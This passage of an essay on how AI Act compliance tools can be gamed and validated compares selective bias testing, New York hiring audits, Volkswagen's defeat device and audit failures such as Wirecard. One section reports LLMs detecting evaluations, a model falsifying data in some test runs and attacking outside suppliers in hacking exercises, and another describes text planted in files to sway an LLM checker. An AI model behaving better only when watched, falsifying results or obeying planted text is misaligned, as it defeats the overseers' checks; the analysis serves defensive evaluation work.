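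To measure how much a developer can gain by choosing which score to publish, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was due to chance, but a developer allowed to publish the higher score would still benefit from it.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also argued that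 helping developers find their best version is a proper use of a benchmark.

Arena's point about new votes seems right for a leaderboard but is less reassuring for a conformity assessment, where the firm files its result and nobody collects more data. Suppose the ranker shortlists 50 per cent of white applicants and 37.5 per cent of Black applicants, a true impact ratio of 0.75. The firm tests it on a sample of 100 Black applicants and enough white ones to fix their rate at 50 per cent. In about one sample out of three, the ranker will by chance shortlist 40 or more of the Black applicants, which gives a ratio of at least 0.8. A firm that draws five samples has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one such result, which it can then file without misreporting any number in the test.

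A dishonest firm would game the check on purpose, but an honest firm can do so unintentionally if it looks for data errors only when the ratio comes out low.

The published New York audits show how much room there is for such choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. The law allows auditors to use "test data" if there are too few real applicants, and some auditors used randomly generated scores. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so the impact ratios will come out close to 1 regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

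In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues found that if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants were distributed like the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

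New York City's rule lets an auditor lawfully exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The rule's worked example compares 14 combinations of sex and race, and only one ratio is below 0.8, the 0.789 for Native American women. They were 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could drop the group and publish a table with no low ratio. Excluding so small a group is reasonable, because shortlisting one more of the 17 would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But because the threshold is a percentage and not a number of people, an auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is more than enough for a reliable figure.

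At the last step, an employer can choose which results to publish. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, and auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for audits and then not posted them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a low one carries little risk from the city, but it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. In Gerchick and colleagues' later and larger collection, 53 per cent of audits include at least one ratio below 0.8, which makes suppression look less complete. Neither study could count unpublished audits.

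Software does not remove these choices. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built a tool to automate the New York audit, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* lists the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the difficulties. A program can calculate the ratio of selection rates correctly, but the result still depends on which applicants the employer includes in the data.

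### Writing the file for its reader

Whoever writes the file can get a better verdict from a document reviewer without changing the system. The CV firm, for example, could write that a recruiter reviews every ranking before a decision. This may be true even if each review takes two seconds, but a reader who has never watched a recruiter at work will take it for effective oversight. Inventing the review would be fabricating evidence, which is a different and more obvious offence. A user can also argue with a chat-based checker until it changes its verdict, again without changing the system.

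Text in the file addressed to an LLM, rather than to the people who will rely on the file, can also sway the model's verdict. Developers train their models to resist this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, says that the rate of resisting malicious instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. About one attempt in 500 still succeeded, and OpenAI supplied the attackers for this test. A compliance tool may well run on an older or cheaper model.

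An honest firm is unlikely to include text addressed to the model by accident, but it can easily write its documents to satisfy the model. Sovrano and colleagues added paragraphs on human oversight because their tool had reported them missing, which is how such a tool is meant to work. A firm games the check if it adds such paragraphs without setting up the oversight. In a small firm, the person who edits the file may not know whether the oversight exists and may assume that it does.

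### Behaving well while someone is watching

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars ran their pollution controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

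Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory emissions tests for years, and a stricter laboratory limit would not have exposed them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. American regulators made the case public in September 2015, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

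An LLM may learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

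OpenAI measured evaluation awareness by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff with new models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6 per cent of the runs, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, found rates of 41.1 to 50.6 per cent in its own tests of Astra, depending on how much reasoning the setting allowed. In one of these tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because of the model's evaluation awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

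A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In OpenAI's replays, Astra received 53 per cent fewer serious misconduct flags than its predecessor. The reduction was about 57 per cent on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, so expressed awareness does not explain the improvement. Unexpressed awareness still might, and the same system card reports that Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

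Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing real was at stake, the test overstated the danger. The institute does not yet know whether this happened.

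The CV ranker might be able to recognise a bias test like the one in Paul and Nandy's framework, which uses requests that differ only in a demographic detail. Forty copies of one CV under different names would not resemble the applications it normally receives. If the ranker ran on an LLM that detected this, names might influence its rankings less during the test than afterwards, and the firm would know no more about it than the auditor. OpenAI's and Apollo's figures come from coding and staged scenarios, so they don't show how often this would happen in hiring.

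### Defences, and how far they reach

An authority can make it harder for a provider to tune its system to the test by publishing the standard and keeping the test cases secret, as exam boards do. This becomes less effective with use, because a notified body gives detailed reasons for a refusal, so the provider can apply again knowing what went wrong. Using new cases each time slows this down, but somebody has to write them and settle the right answers. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test by its general appearance.

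Limiting test attempts or making all of them visible works better against selective testing. Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard never withdraw a score, and suggest a limit of perhaps three versions tested at once. A market surveillance authority could ask the CV firm for every test run, not just the last. A governance platform can record runs automatically, but only those the firm carries out there.

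Spot checks on live systems are like testing a car on the road instead of in a laboratory. An authority could send matched applications through an employer's ordinary recruitment page, where the ranker would receive no particular signal of a test. The authority would need many applications to separate bias from chance, and these would take up the time of recruiters who had done nothing wrong. In New York, the city department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools, according to DLA Piper. A demonstration arranged by the employer is more like a laboratory test.

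Logs let an assessor see what the system did when nobody was testing it. They also make tests more realistic, as OpenAI's replays show. When another model tried to identify the original in each pair of original and replayed runs, it picked the replay 42.6 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. Even so, signs of evaluation awareness were far more common in the replays than in the original runs, where they appeared only 0.76 per cent of the time, though the originals came from a mix of models. In hiring, an assessor cannot calculate an impact ratio from logs that omit applicants' sex or race, and most of the New York audits had such gaps.

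Penalties only deter people who expect to be caught. New York's maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city finds one problem for every 17 that exist, as it did in the comptroller's comparison, the expected cost of a year's violation is at most about $32,000. A discrimination suit could cost much more, so the law may make it cheaper to stay silent. The AI Act's fines are higher for large companies, and its separate fine for misleading an authority applies directly to a doctored file. Fines will not deter a data scientist who does not realise that rerunning a test until it passes is a problem.

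### Whether a shared tool makes one trick reusable

Human assessors can be gamed too, and their record in these cases is poor. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland's inspectors for years, New York's reviewers missed at least 16 of 17 potential problems, and independent auditors signed bias audits of random numbers. Software would probably have done better in the last two cases. A script can check whether a published table contains every figure the law requires.

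A weakness in a tool is easier to exploit than one in a human assessor. Yang and colleagues' LLM checker costs about $3 a run, so at that price a provider could test a submission against a tool 100 times for $300. A hundred human assessments at €7,500 each would cost €750,000, and the assessor would get suspicious well before the end. A trick that works on one lawyer may fail on the next, whereas every customer of a tool faces the same software.

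In the earlier example of 1,000 providers, 200 of them non-compliant, the tool issued 20 false passes among 740. If a consultant discovers a trick that always works and sells it to 50 of the 200, the tool passes those 50 and, as before, a tenth of the other 150. That makes 65 false passes out of 785, or 8.3 per cent. The tool's miss rate rises from 10 to 32.5 per cent, although neither the software nor the vendor's advertised figure has changed. Volkswagen similarly spread its trick by copying one piece of software into millions of cars.

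A shared tool also has an advantage over a thousand separate assessors. Once the vendor learns of the trick, it can fix the software for everyone and rerun every stored file, which would expose the 50 customers in a day. This depends on the vendor keeping the files and being willing to fail its own customers. The authorities could require such reruns, or hold the files and rerun them themselves. Neither would be possible with free questionnaires that store nothing.

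## What failures in financial auditing show

Financial auditors also check claims made by clients who pay them and sometimes deceive them. They have used software to analyse clients' records for decades, and regulators inspect their work and publish the results. AI compliance tools have no comparable history, so auditing is the best available guide to what automated checks catch and miss.

### How an audit gains confidence

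An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The auditor works out where such errors are likely, tests the company's internal controls, and then checks individual items, for example by comparing an invoice with the order, the delivery note and the payment. This process provides "reasonable" assurance, which is less than certainty.

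The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets the American standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve them. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that an auditor needs enough relevant and reliable evidence. Reliability depends partly on whether the evidence comes from the company itself.

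Suppose a furniture maker has recorded 40,000 sales, of which 2 per cent are invented. A random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one invented sale. The auditor may still not recognise it, because whoever invented the sale probably invented an invoice and a delivery note to match. A letter from the supposed customer saying that it never ordered anything would show that the sale was invented. Random sampling reduces the risk of missing invented sales by chance, but the auditor also needs evidence from outside the company to guard against deceit.

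Much of the rest of an audit depends on professional judgement, such as deciding how large an error must be to matter and whether the company's estimate of its bad debts is plausible. Afterwards, the PCAOB reviews some of the audits, every year at firms that audit at least 100 listed companies and at least every three years at other firms.

Software lets the auditor examine all 40,000 sales. It can list every sale above a set amount, or every sale whose shipping date does not match the invoice, and machine learning can pick out unusual patterns that nobody thought to specify. Auditors mainly use such analysis to find where the risks are, and increasingly to test the items themselves. For the furniture maker, it raises the chance of looking at an invented sale from 95 to 100 per cent. It raises the chance of recognising that the sale is fake only if whoever invented it left an inconsistency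 in the records.

### How six firms certify their own tools

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, asked the country's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they make sure that their tools work (*Thematic Review*, 2025). The FRC calls the process "certification", but each firm approves tools for its own auditors, with no outside body involved. Most of the tools come from the firm itself or its international network. In the AI Act's terms, this is closer to internal control than to assessment by a notified body.

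Once a firm approves the business case for a new tool, specialists build or buy it, and the team responsible for the firm's audit methods checks that it fits them. Testers then compare the tool's output with what they expect, or read its code. Firms often try a tool on a few audits first, sometimes choosing lower-risk clients, and most keep a directory of approved tools. When an audit team writes its own analysis for one client, most firms require the team to fill in a form showing that the analysis is reliable.

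Only two of the six firms recorded a tool's limitations, or restrictions on its use, in the certification form. The others said they told auditors about limits through training and guidance where relevant. But firms usually give formal training only on tools that many audits will use, so auditors who pick a less common tool depend on the guidance to include its limits.

Despite years of experience, large budgets and questions from a regulator, none of the firms formally measured whether the tools made audits better. They counted how many teams used the more popular tools, mainly to manage software licences, and one firm reported usage against targets. High usage could mean that a tool is useful, or only that managers expect people to use it.

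All six firms tested whether a tool produces reliable output from the data it receives, but left the audit team to make sure those data are complete and accurate. Some certification forms did not make this clear. The division is sensible because a central team cannot know every client's records, but it means the certificate covers only the calculation. A vendor that certified an AI compliance tool in the same way would be vouching only for the software.

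The FRC gathered this evidence in 2024, so practice may have improved since. The regulator relied mostly on the firms' own answers and documents and on a small sample of tools. The firms were planning extra checks for tools that use AI, and the FRC urged them to hurry because auditors were already using some of these tools. Some older tools had never gone through formal certification.

### Three risks in the newer tools

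The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers tools built on LLMs, including agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. It divides the risks to audit quality into three categories, and the table gives an example of each and a counterpart in the CV firm's assessment.

| Risk | In an audit | In the assessment of the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | An LLM summarises the board minutes and leaves out a lawsuit | The tool's report leaves out that nobody tested for age bias |
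| Misuse of output | A tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes this for a summary of everything in them | The head of product reads "all sections present" as "compliant" |
| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's rules treat a weak check of every contract as equal to a thorough check of a sample | The firm's procedure lets a clean report stand in for the examination that Annex VI requires |

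Deficient output includes hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies, and it can arise even when every part of a system works as designed. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to check a company's controls one by one and then add up the results. The tool does so correctly, but its overall rating is too high because nobody asked it to look for a weakness that several controls share. A tool that assesses compliance with the AI Act article by article could make the same mistake.

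The third risk is that a firm overestimates the evidence an LLM provides, which makes every audit that follows its method weaker than it looks. This risk is the hardest to see because it can arise even when the tool is accurate and the auditor follows the firm's instructions exactly. An LLM may examine every contract but give weaker evidence about each one than a person who reads it closely. The FRC says it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically, so the firm has to judge how much the LLM's check is worth.

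Two invented cases in the guidance show how the acceptable error rate depends on what people do with a tool's output. In the first, an LLM summarises board minutes, and the firm can accept some mistakes because the auditor must still read the minutes. In the second, a tool scores sales contracts for risk, and auditors test only those above a threshold. Nobody checks the classifications one by one, so the tool's accuracy in testing is the main evidence that it finds the right contracts, and the firm has to allow for its errors when setting the threshold. Similarly, a tool used to assess the CV ranker could be allowed more errors if it advises the signatory than if it replaces the signatory's judgement.

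The FRC also argues, persuasively, that a firm may reasonably accept more errors from AI if the procedure using it would reduce the overall risk of a wrong opinion by much more than the alternatives. A tool that misses one fault in ten could be a large improvement for a forty-person company whose founder would otherwise skim the technical documentation before signing. But the argument depends on knowing roughly how often the tool fails, which the six firms did not measure in live audits and most sellers of compliance tools do not publish.

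The FRC also suggests having a different LLM review the first one's work, but gives no figures for this. Kohli measured correlated errors across nine models, which suggests that the second LLM would add less than an auditor might hope.

### What the American rules now require

PCAOB inspectors had already found that some auditors using simpler software broke the board's standards when they judged whether client data were relevant and reliable, or when they dealt with items the software had flagged. The board's investor advisory group also worried that auditors relied too much on information the client had produced. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards on "technology-assisted analysis", and the SEC approved the changes that August. They apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they first affect audits of 2026 accounts.

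Audit rules now explicitly require auditors who use software to pick out suspicious transactions to investigate them and consider what they reveal about the accounts and the company's controls. An auditor who uses one analysis for two purposes, such as finding risks and testing transactions, must achieve both. The rules also clarify that a "test of details" applies a suitable check to each item the auditor selects. Auditors must perform such tests wherever they see a significant risk, and analysing totals and trends is not enough.

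The most relevant change concerns electronic documents that a company received from outsiders and passes to its auditor, such as purchase orders or records of payments. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company altered it or the controls that should prevent alteration. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxed the testing requirement. The board will not penalise an auditor for skipping this testing if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility of an alteration that would make the information unreliable.

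That exception saves work on routine documents, but an auditor can most easily call the possibility remote when the client seems trustworthy, as successful fraudsters do. The test also looks for changes the company made after receiving a document, so a false document supplied by an outside accomplice would pass.

A separate standard requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties, or to obtain reliable evidence by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains (Federal Register, 2023). It took effect for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Neither set of rules was written specifically for AI. The PCAOB's agenda, in *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists planned staff guidance on the use of what it calls "super intelligence" by companies and their auditors.

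### EY's fall from 28 to 5 per cent

EY's US inspection results are the best evidence that technology can improve audits. When PCAOB inspectors find that a firm signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, they list the audit as deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) lists three of the 64 EY audits reviewed as deficient, down from 18 of 64 a year earlier and 22 of 59 the year before that. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the other large firms improved too.

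| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

EY attributed its result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI and data analysis. The claim is plausible because software that standardises an audit can stop a team from forgetting a step, and forgotten or half-finished steps are among the faults inspectors find.

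Chance is an unlikely explanation. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, puts the odds at 1 in 6,000. He had Claude do the calculation and then checked it. The figure is the chance of so large a fall if EY's true deficiency rate had stayed the same, and it assumes that inspectors pick audits at random, which they mostly don't. The PCAOB warns that its selection is not representative and that results from different years are not necessarily comparable. But in both years it chose 48 of EY's audits for their risk, 12 at random and four for special topics. Among the 48 chosen for risk, deficient audits fell from 17 to three, so a different mix of selection methods cannot explain the change.

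A more lenient regulator might explain why the Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 8 per cent, when the earlier trend would have put it at 14 to 17 per cent. Kramer points out that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms see a draft of their report and can challenge its findings in private. The Big Four's reports all carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last, which could mean that the board was considering challenges. Kramer admits that his explanation piles one speculation on another, since the process is confidential, but he finds it even more speculative to assume that four firms transformed their audits at the same time.

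Smaller firms improved sharply as well, which fits either a general improvement or a general relaxation. The figures cannot separate the two.

The timing also weakens the case for technology. EY's chart in *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025) shows a rate of 46 per cent in the 2022 inspections. The fall therefore began from an unusually high point, and before the firm launched the $1 billion programme in 2024. That programme also paid for training and higher salaries, and EY removed unnecessary steps from its audits. Nobody outside the firm can tell how much each change contributed.

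None of this is evidence about LLMs. Richard Jackson, a technology chief at EY, told CFO Dive that the programme had included "traditional AI" and that the firm began introducing generative and agentic AI only in 2026. The inspectors mostly reviewed audits of 2024 accounts, so the newer tools came too late to affect the results.

A deficiency rate measures how often auditors had too little evidence for their opinion, not how often the opinion was wrong. The 2024 inspections found 18 deficient EY audits. One of those clients later restated its accounts, and that client and another revised their reports on internal controls. The PCAOB often cannot tell whether the other clients' accounts were correct, because it does not have access to their books. An inspector of AI Act assessments would have the same difficulty if the provider had kept only the tool's report.

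The deficiency rates may soon become less important. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, the new board plans to inspect each firm's overall system of quality control and focus less on faults in particular audits. A firm with good procedures could still reach a wrong verdict, as is also true under Article 17 of the AI Act.

### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

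Wirecard was a German payments company that the stock market once valued above Deutsche Bank. EY audited its accounts for about a decade and repeatedly gave them clean opinions. In June 2020 the company disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency.

On paper, half of Wirecard's revenue and all its profit came from partner companies in Asia that processed payments in places where Wirecard had no licence. Their payments to Wirecard supposedly went into trust accounts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reported that from 2016 to 2018, EY did not ask OCBC directly whether it held the money. It relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws as a reason.

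OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held such an account there, according to Fortune (2020). By then Wirecard claimed to have moved the money to the Philippines, where two banks said the statements EY had received were false. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special audit, could not confirm that the money existed.

Better analysis of Wirecard's records would not have settled whether the cash was there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a client's bank balance is invented. A tool compares the ledger with the statements the client supplied. Real balances pass this test 99 per cent of the time, and invented ones pass 95 per cent of the time because the forger made the statements match. After a pass, the chance that the balance is invented is still 0.96 per cent. If the auditor asks the bank, and only 2 per cent of invented balances pass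 that check, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. A better matching tool would change little, because the same person wrote both documents.

Software might still have raised the alarm. Martin Wambach, an auditor who investigated EY's work for the German parliament, found that Wirecard's data were too coarse to check individual transactions from the Asian partners. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* quotes his conclusion that EY had apparently validated the revenue "only indirectly", through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. Wambach also noted that this revenue never led to cash inflows. A tool that needed transaction-level data would have returned an error, and EY should then have refused to sign until the data arrived. But a tool that treated missing facts as no violation, as Code-as-Auditor did, would have cleared Wirecard's revenue.

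Outside evidence can also fail if its source depends on the client. *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that in March 2016 a statement by the trustee nearly exposed the truth because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had not coordinated. Wirecard's managers scrambled for an explanation, and the trustee then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. The auditors had found the contradiction but resolved it by asking the same person again. A provider whose compliance tool flags a missing bias test can do much the same by asking the data scientist to confirm that the test took place.

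EY says that it was deceived and that its auditors acted professionally and in good faith. Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from new audits of listed and similar companies. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court upheld a ruling that had weakened thousands of shareholders' hopes of damages from EY, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). The decision ended a model case meant to decide questions common to many claims. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that the investors' lawyers welcomed the decision and want to resume the suspended individual suits. According to *WDH/Wirecard* (2026), the criminal court in Munich expects to deliver its verdict on 14 January 2027, more than six years after the collapse.

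### Deloitte Australia's invented references

Deloitte Australia's failure involved an assurance review rather than an audit of accounts, which makes it more relevant to AI compliance. In late 2024, Australia's employment department hired the firm for about A$440,000 to examine the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework. The system automatically penalises jobseekers who miss obligations such as appointments, for example by suspending their welfare payments. Deloitte had to assess, among other things, whether the system's rules matched the law. The system's owner was therefore paying for the check on its legal compliance.

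The report, published in mid-2025, found that the department could not properly trace the system's rules back to the legislation. Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

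The department published a corrected version in October 2025. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127, and a new passage disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

That defence may be right about the findings on the IT system, which a team could establish from the code and the department's own documents without citing any professor. Rudge objected to the rest. The corrected version replaced some invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on a particular source. Readers have less reason to believe a conclusion when they learn that its author added the evidence afterwards, even if that evidence is genuine.

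Deloitte's reviewers should have run a script to look up every title in a library catalogue. It would probably have caught most of the invented works in minutes, but it could not have checked whether a real paper supported the sentence that cited it, which takes a reader who knows the subject. In the FRC's terms, the invented references were deficient output, and neither the firm's review nor the client stopped them. They came to light because the department had published the report and an expert happened to read it closely. Under the AI Act, a provider's technical documentation is not public, so an outside expert like Rudge would not normally see the CV firm's file.

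### Failures caused by the tool itself

In the Wirecard and Deloitte Australia cases, people accepted evidence they should have checked, although an LLM had apparently invented some of the evidence in the second case. There are few clear public examples of an audit tool's miscalculation leading to a wrong opinion on a company's accounts, and the FRC's review and guidance describe none. The PCAOB's complaints about technology-assisted analysis are about what auditors did with the data and the flagged items, not about faults in the software.

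This may mean that the tools are reliable, which is likely for simple ones. Software that adds up 40,000 invoices seldom gets the sum wrong. But the official sources would probably not reveal a tool's failure. The PCAOB's report on EY sorts deficiencies by audit area, type of test and auditing standard, with no category for faulty software. The firms do not measure how their tools affect audit quality, and a missed fraud goes unnoticed until the company collapses. An auditor whose tool failed would have little reason to publicise it, and regulators would still hold the auditor responsible for the opinion.

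LLM tools are newer than programs that add up invoices and make different errors, so the scarcity of past failures is weak evidence that LLM tools are reliable.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Financial auditing and AI assessment are most alike in the evidence they use. Auditors and AI assessors both depend largely on records written by the party they are examining, and a tool that reads more of those records, or reads them faster, does not make them more accurate. PIP's inspectors in the medical-device case also relied on such records, as did Delve's auditors, if the allegations are right. Auditing also shows that specialists can use software for years without measuring whether it improves their verdicts.

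The institutions around the two activities differ much more.

| | Audit of a company's accounts | Assessment of the CV ranker with a compliance tool |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A ledger whose entries should match records kept by banks, customers and suppliers | A file that the provider writes about itself |
| Standards | Detailed accounting and auditing standards, revised over decades | One harmonised standard, for quality management, and none yet for Articles 9 to 15 |
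| Who assesses | An independent auditor | The provider |
| Inspectors | Regulators review the auditors' work, and the PCAOB publishes the results | An authority can inspect the provider, but nobody routinely reviews the tool |
| Liability | The audit firm signs, and regulators can fine it or bar it from new clients | The provider signs, and the tool's seller usually limits its liability by contract |

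The most important difference between auditing a furniture maker's accounts and auditing a CV-ranking firm's compliance is that the accounts can be checked against independent records. Every sale in the furniture maker's ledger should lead to a payment, which a bank with no interest in the company's success will also have recorded. If the CV firm writes that recruiters review each ranking carefully, no comparable independent record exists. The employers who use the ranker may have logs, but they are also the firm's customers and may not want to find a problem.

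Standards make it easier to say when an audit has gone wrong. An inspector can point to the rule on confirming cash and show that the auditor did not follow it. An assessor who decides that the ranker's accuracy is "appropriate" has broken no comparable rule, even if most experts would disagree. Inspectors also criticise auditors' harder judgements, such as the value of a patent or the size of future insurance claims, but they can do so because they have decades of standards and earlier cases to compare with.

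The Wirecard case is a reason not to overstate this difference. The company's auditor was independent, inspected, potentially liable and bound by mature standards, yet it accepted screenshots as evidence. If those safeguards could not prevent such a failure, there is little reason to think that a compliance tool with almost none of them is safer merely because it is automated.

AI assessment also has an important advantage over financial auditing. An assessor can rerun the CV ranker on applications the firm has never seen, whereas nobody can rerun Wirecard's 2018 sales to check whether the customers were real. A good result would not be conclusive, because the ranker might detect the test and behave better than usual. But a bad result, such as the ranker shortlisting suitable applicants over fifty at half the rate of younger ones, would contradict a favourable file even if nobody at the firm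 admitted anything.

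## How a compliance tool could be validated

A buyer can test a compliance tool by giving it files with known faults and counting how many it passes, much as one can test the CV ranker on applications the firm has never seen. Aircraft makers, car makers and laboratories have checked their tools and methods this way for decades. The published tests of AI compliance tools are still too small to justify signing a declaration of conformity.

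### What a vendor would have to show

The vendor should first state the tool's purpose specifically enough to test, for example "reads English technical documentation for hiring systems and reports breaches of Articles 9 to 15" rather than "checks EU AI Act compliance". From the specific statement, the CV firm can see that the tool will not look at its code, and a bank can see that the results may not hold for credit scoring.

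Within that scope, the most important figure is the false-pass rate, the share of non-compliant cases that the tool passes. The vendor should report it for each requirement, because a tool can be good at finding missing logs and poor at judging human oversight. Overall accuracy can make the false-pass rate look better or worse than it is. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, an LLM judge agreed with human raters on only 88.3 per cent of answers, but most of its errors were rejections of answers the raters had accepted. The raters considered 28 per cent of the answers wrong, and the judge accepted about one in thirty of those, a false-pass rate of roughly 3 per cent.

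*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows the opposite danger. The researchers detected invented references with an automatic checker followed by an LLM judge, which together matched hand-checked labels 96 per cent of the time, above the 90 per cent minimum set in advance. But this result did not rule out a judge that called every reference real, so they drew another 150 citations with more fakes among them. The results were weakest for references that the checker had accepted and the judge therefore never examined, where the checker was right about only 12 of 20. A compliance vendor should likewise have people examine a sample of the files its tool clears, since nobody else has a reason to look at them.

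The tool also has to give the same verdict on the same file. Suppose it catches a fault 90 per cent of the time, independently on each run. A firm that runs it five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report, although testing each case once would show a false-pass rate of 10 per cent.

A separate test should measure how well the tool resists gaming. In it, testers try to turn a fail into a pass by rewriting the file without changing the system. The vendor should publish how many faults the testers hid and how many attempts they had, because the first number is hard to interpret without the second.

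### Building the test

The vendor first freezes a version of the tool, including its model, prompts and settings. It then gives this version to an organiser that holds the test cases and has no stake in the result.

The organiser needs real technical documentation with known defects. At first, this could include early drafts that providers' own lawyers rejected, and later, files that market surveillance authorities find deficient. Real files will be scarce before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and the organiser will only know about the faults that somebody noticed. The organiser can therefore also plant defects in good files. It might remove the age-bias test from the CV ranker's file, change the country that the training CVs came from in one section only, or describe a bias test that does not appear in the logs. The last defect is a fair test only for a tool that has access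 to the logs, which is another reason to define the scope first.

Planting a breach can leave other signs of editing. If the editor deletes a section but leaves it in the table of contents, the tool may detect the editing rather than the breach. The organiser should therefore also make harmless edits to compliant files. The test needs compliant files anyway, because a tool that fails every file has a false-pass rate of zero.

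At least three experts then read every file without seeing the tool's verdict, each other's opinions or the list of planted defects. This review is needed because the original files may contain faults that the organiser did not plant. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested LLM judges by planting false claims, then reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. None was a genuine false alarm, and in 22 of them the judge had found a different, real error. Without that review, the judges would have been marked down for finding real errors that had not been planted.

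The vendor may see practice cases but not the test cases. The organiser runs the tool several times on each test case, sometimes with the sections in a different order, and reports the results as counts for each article. A buyer can see the sample size from "missed 3 of 60 under Article 10", whereas "95 per cent" could come from a sample of twenty.

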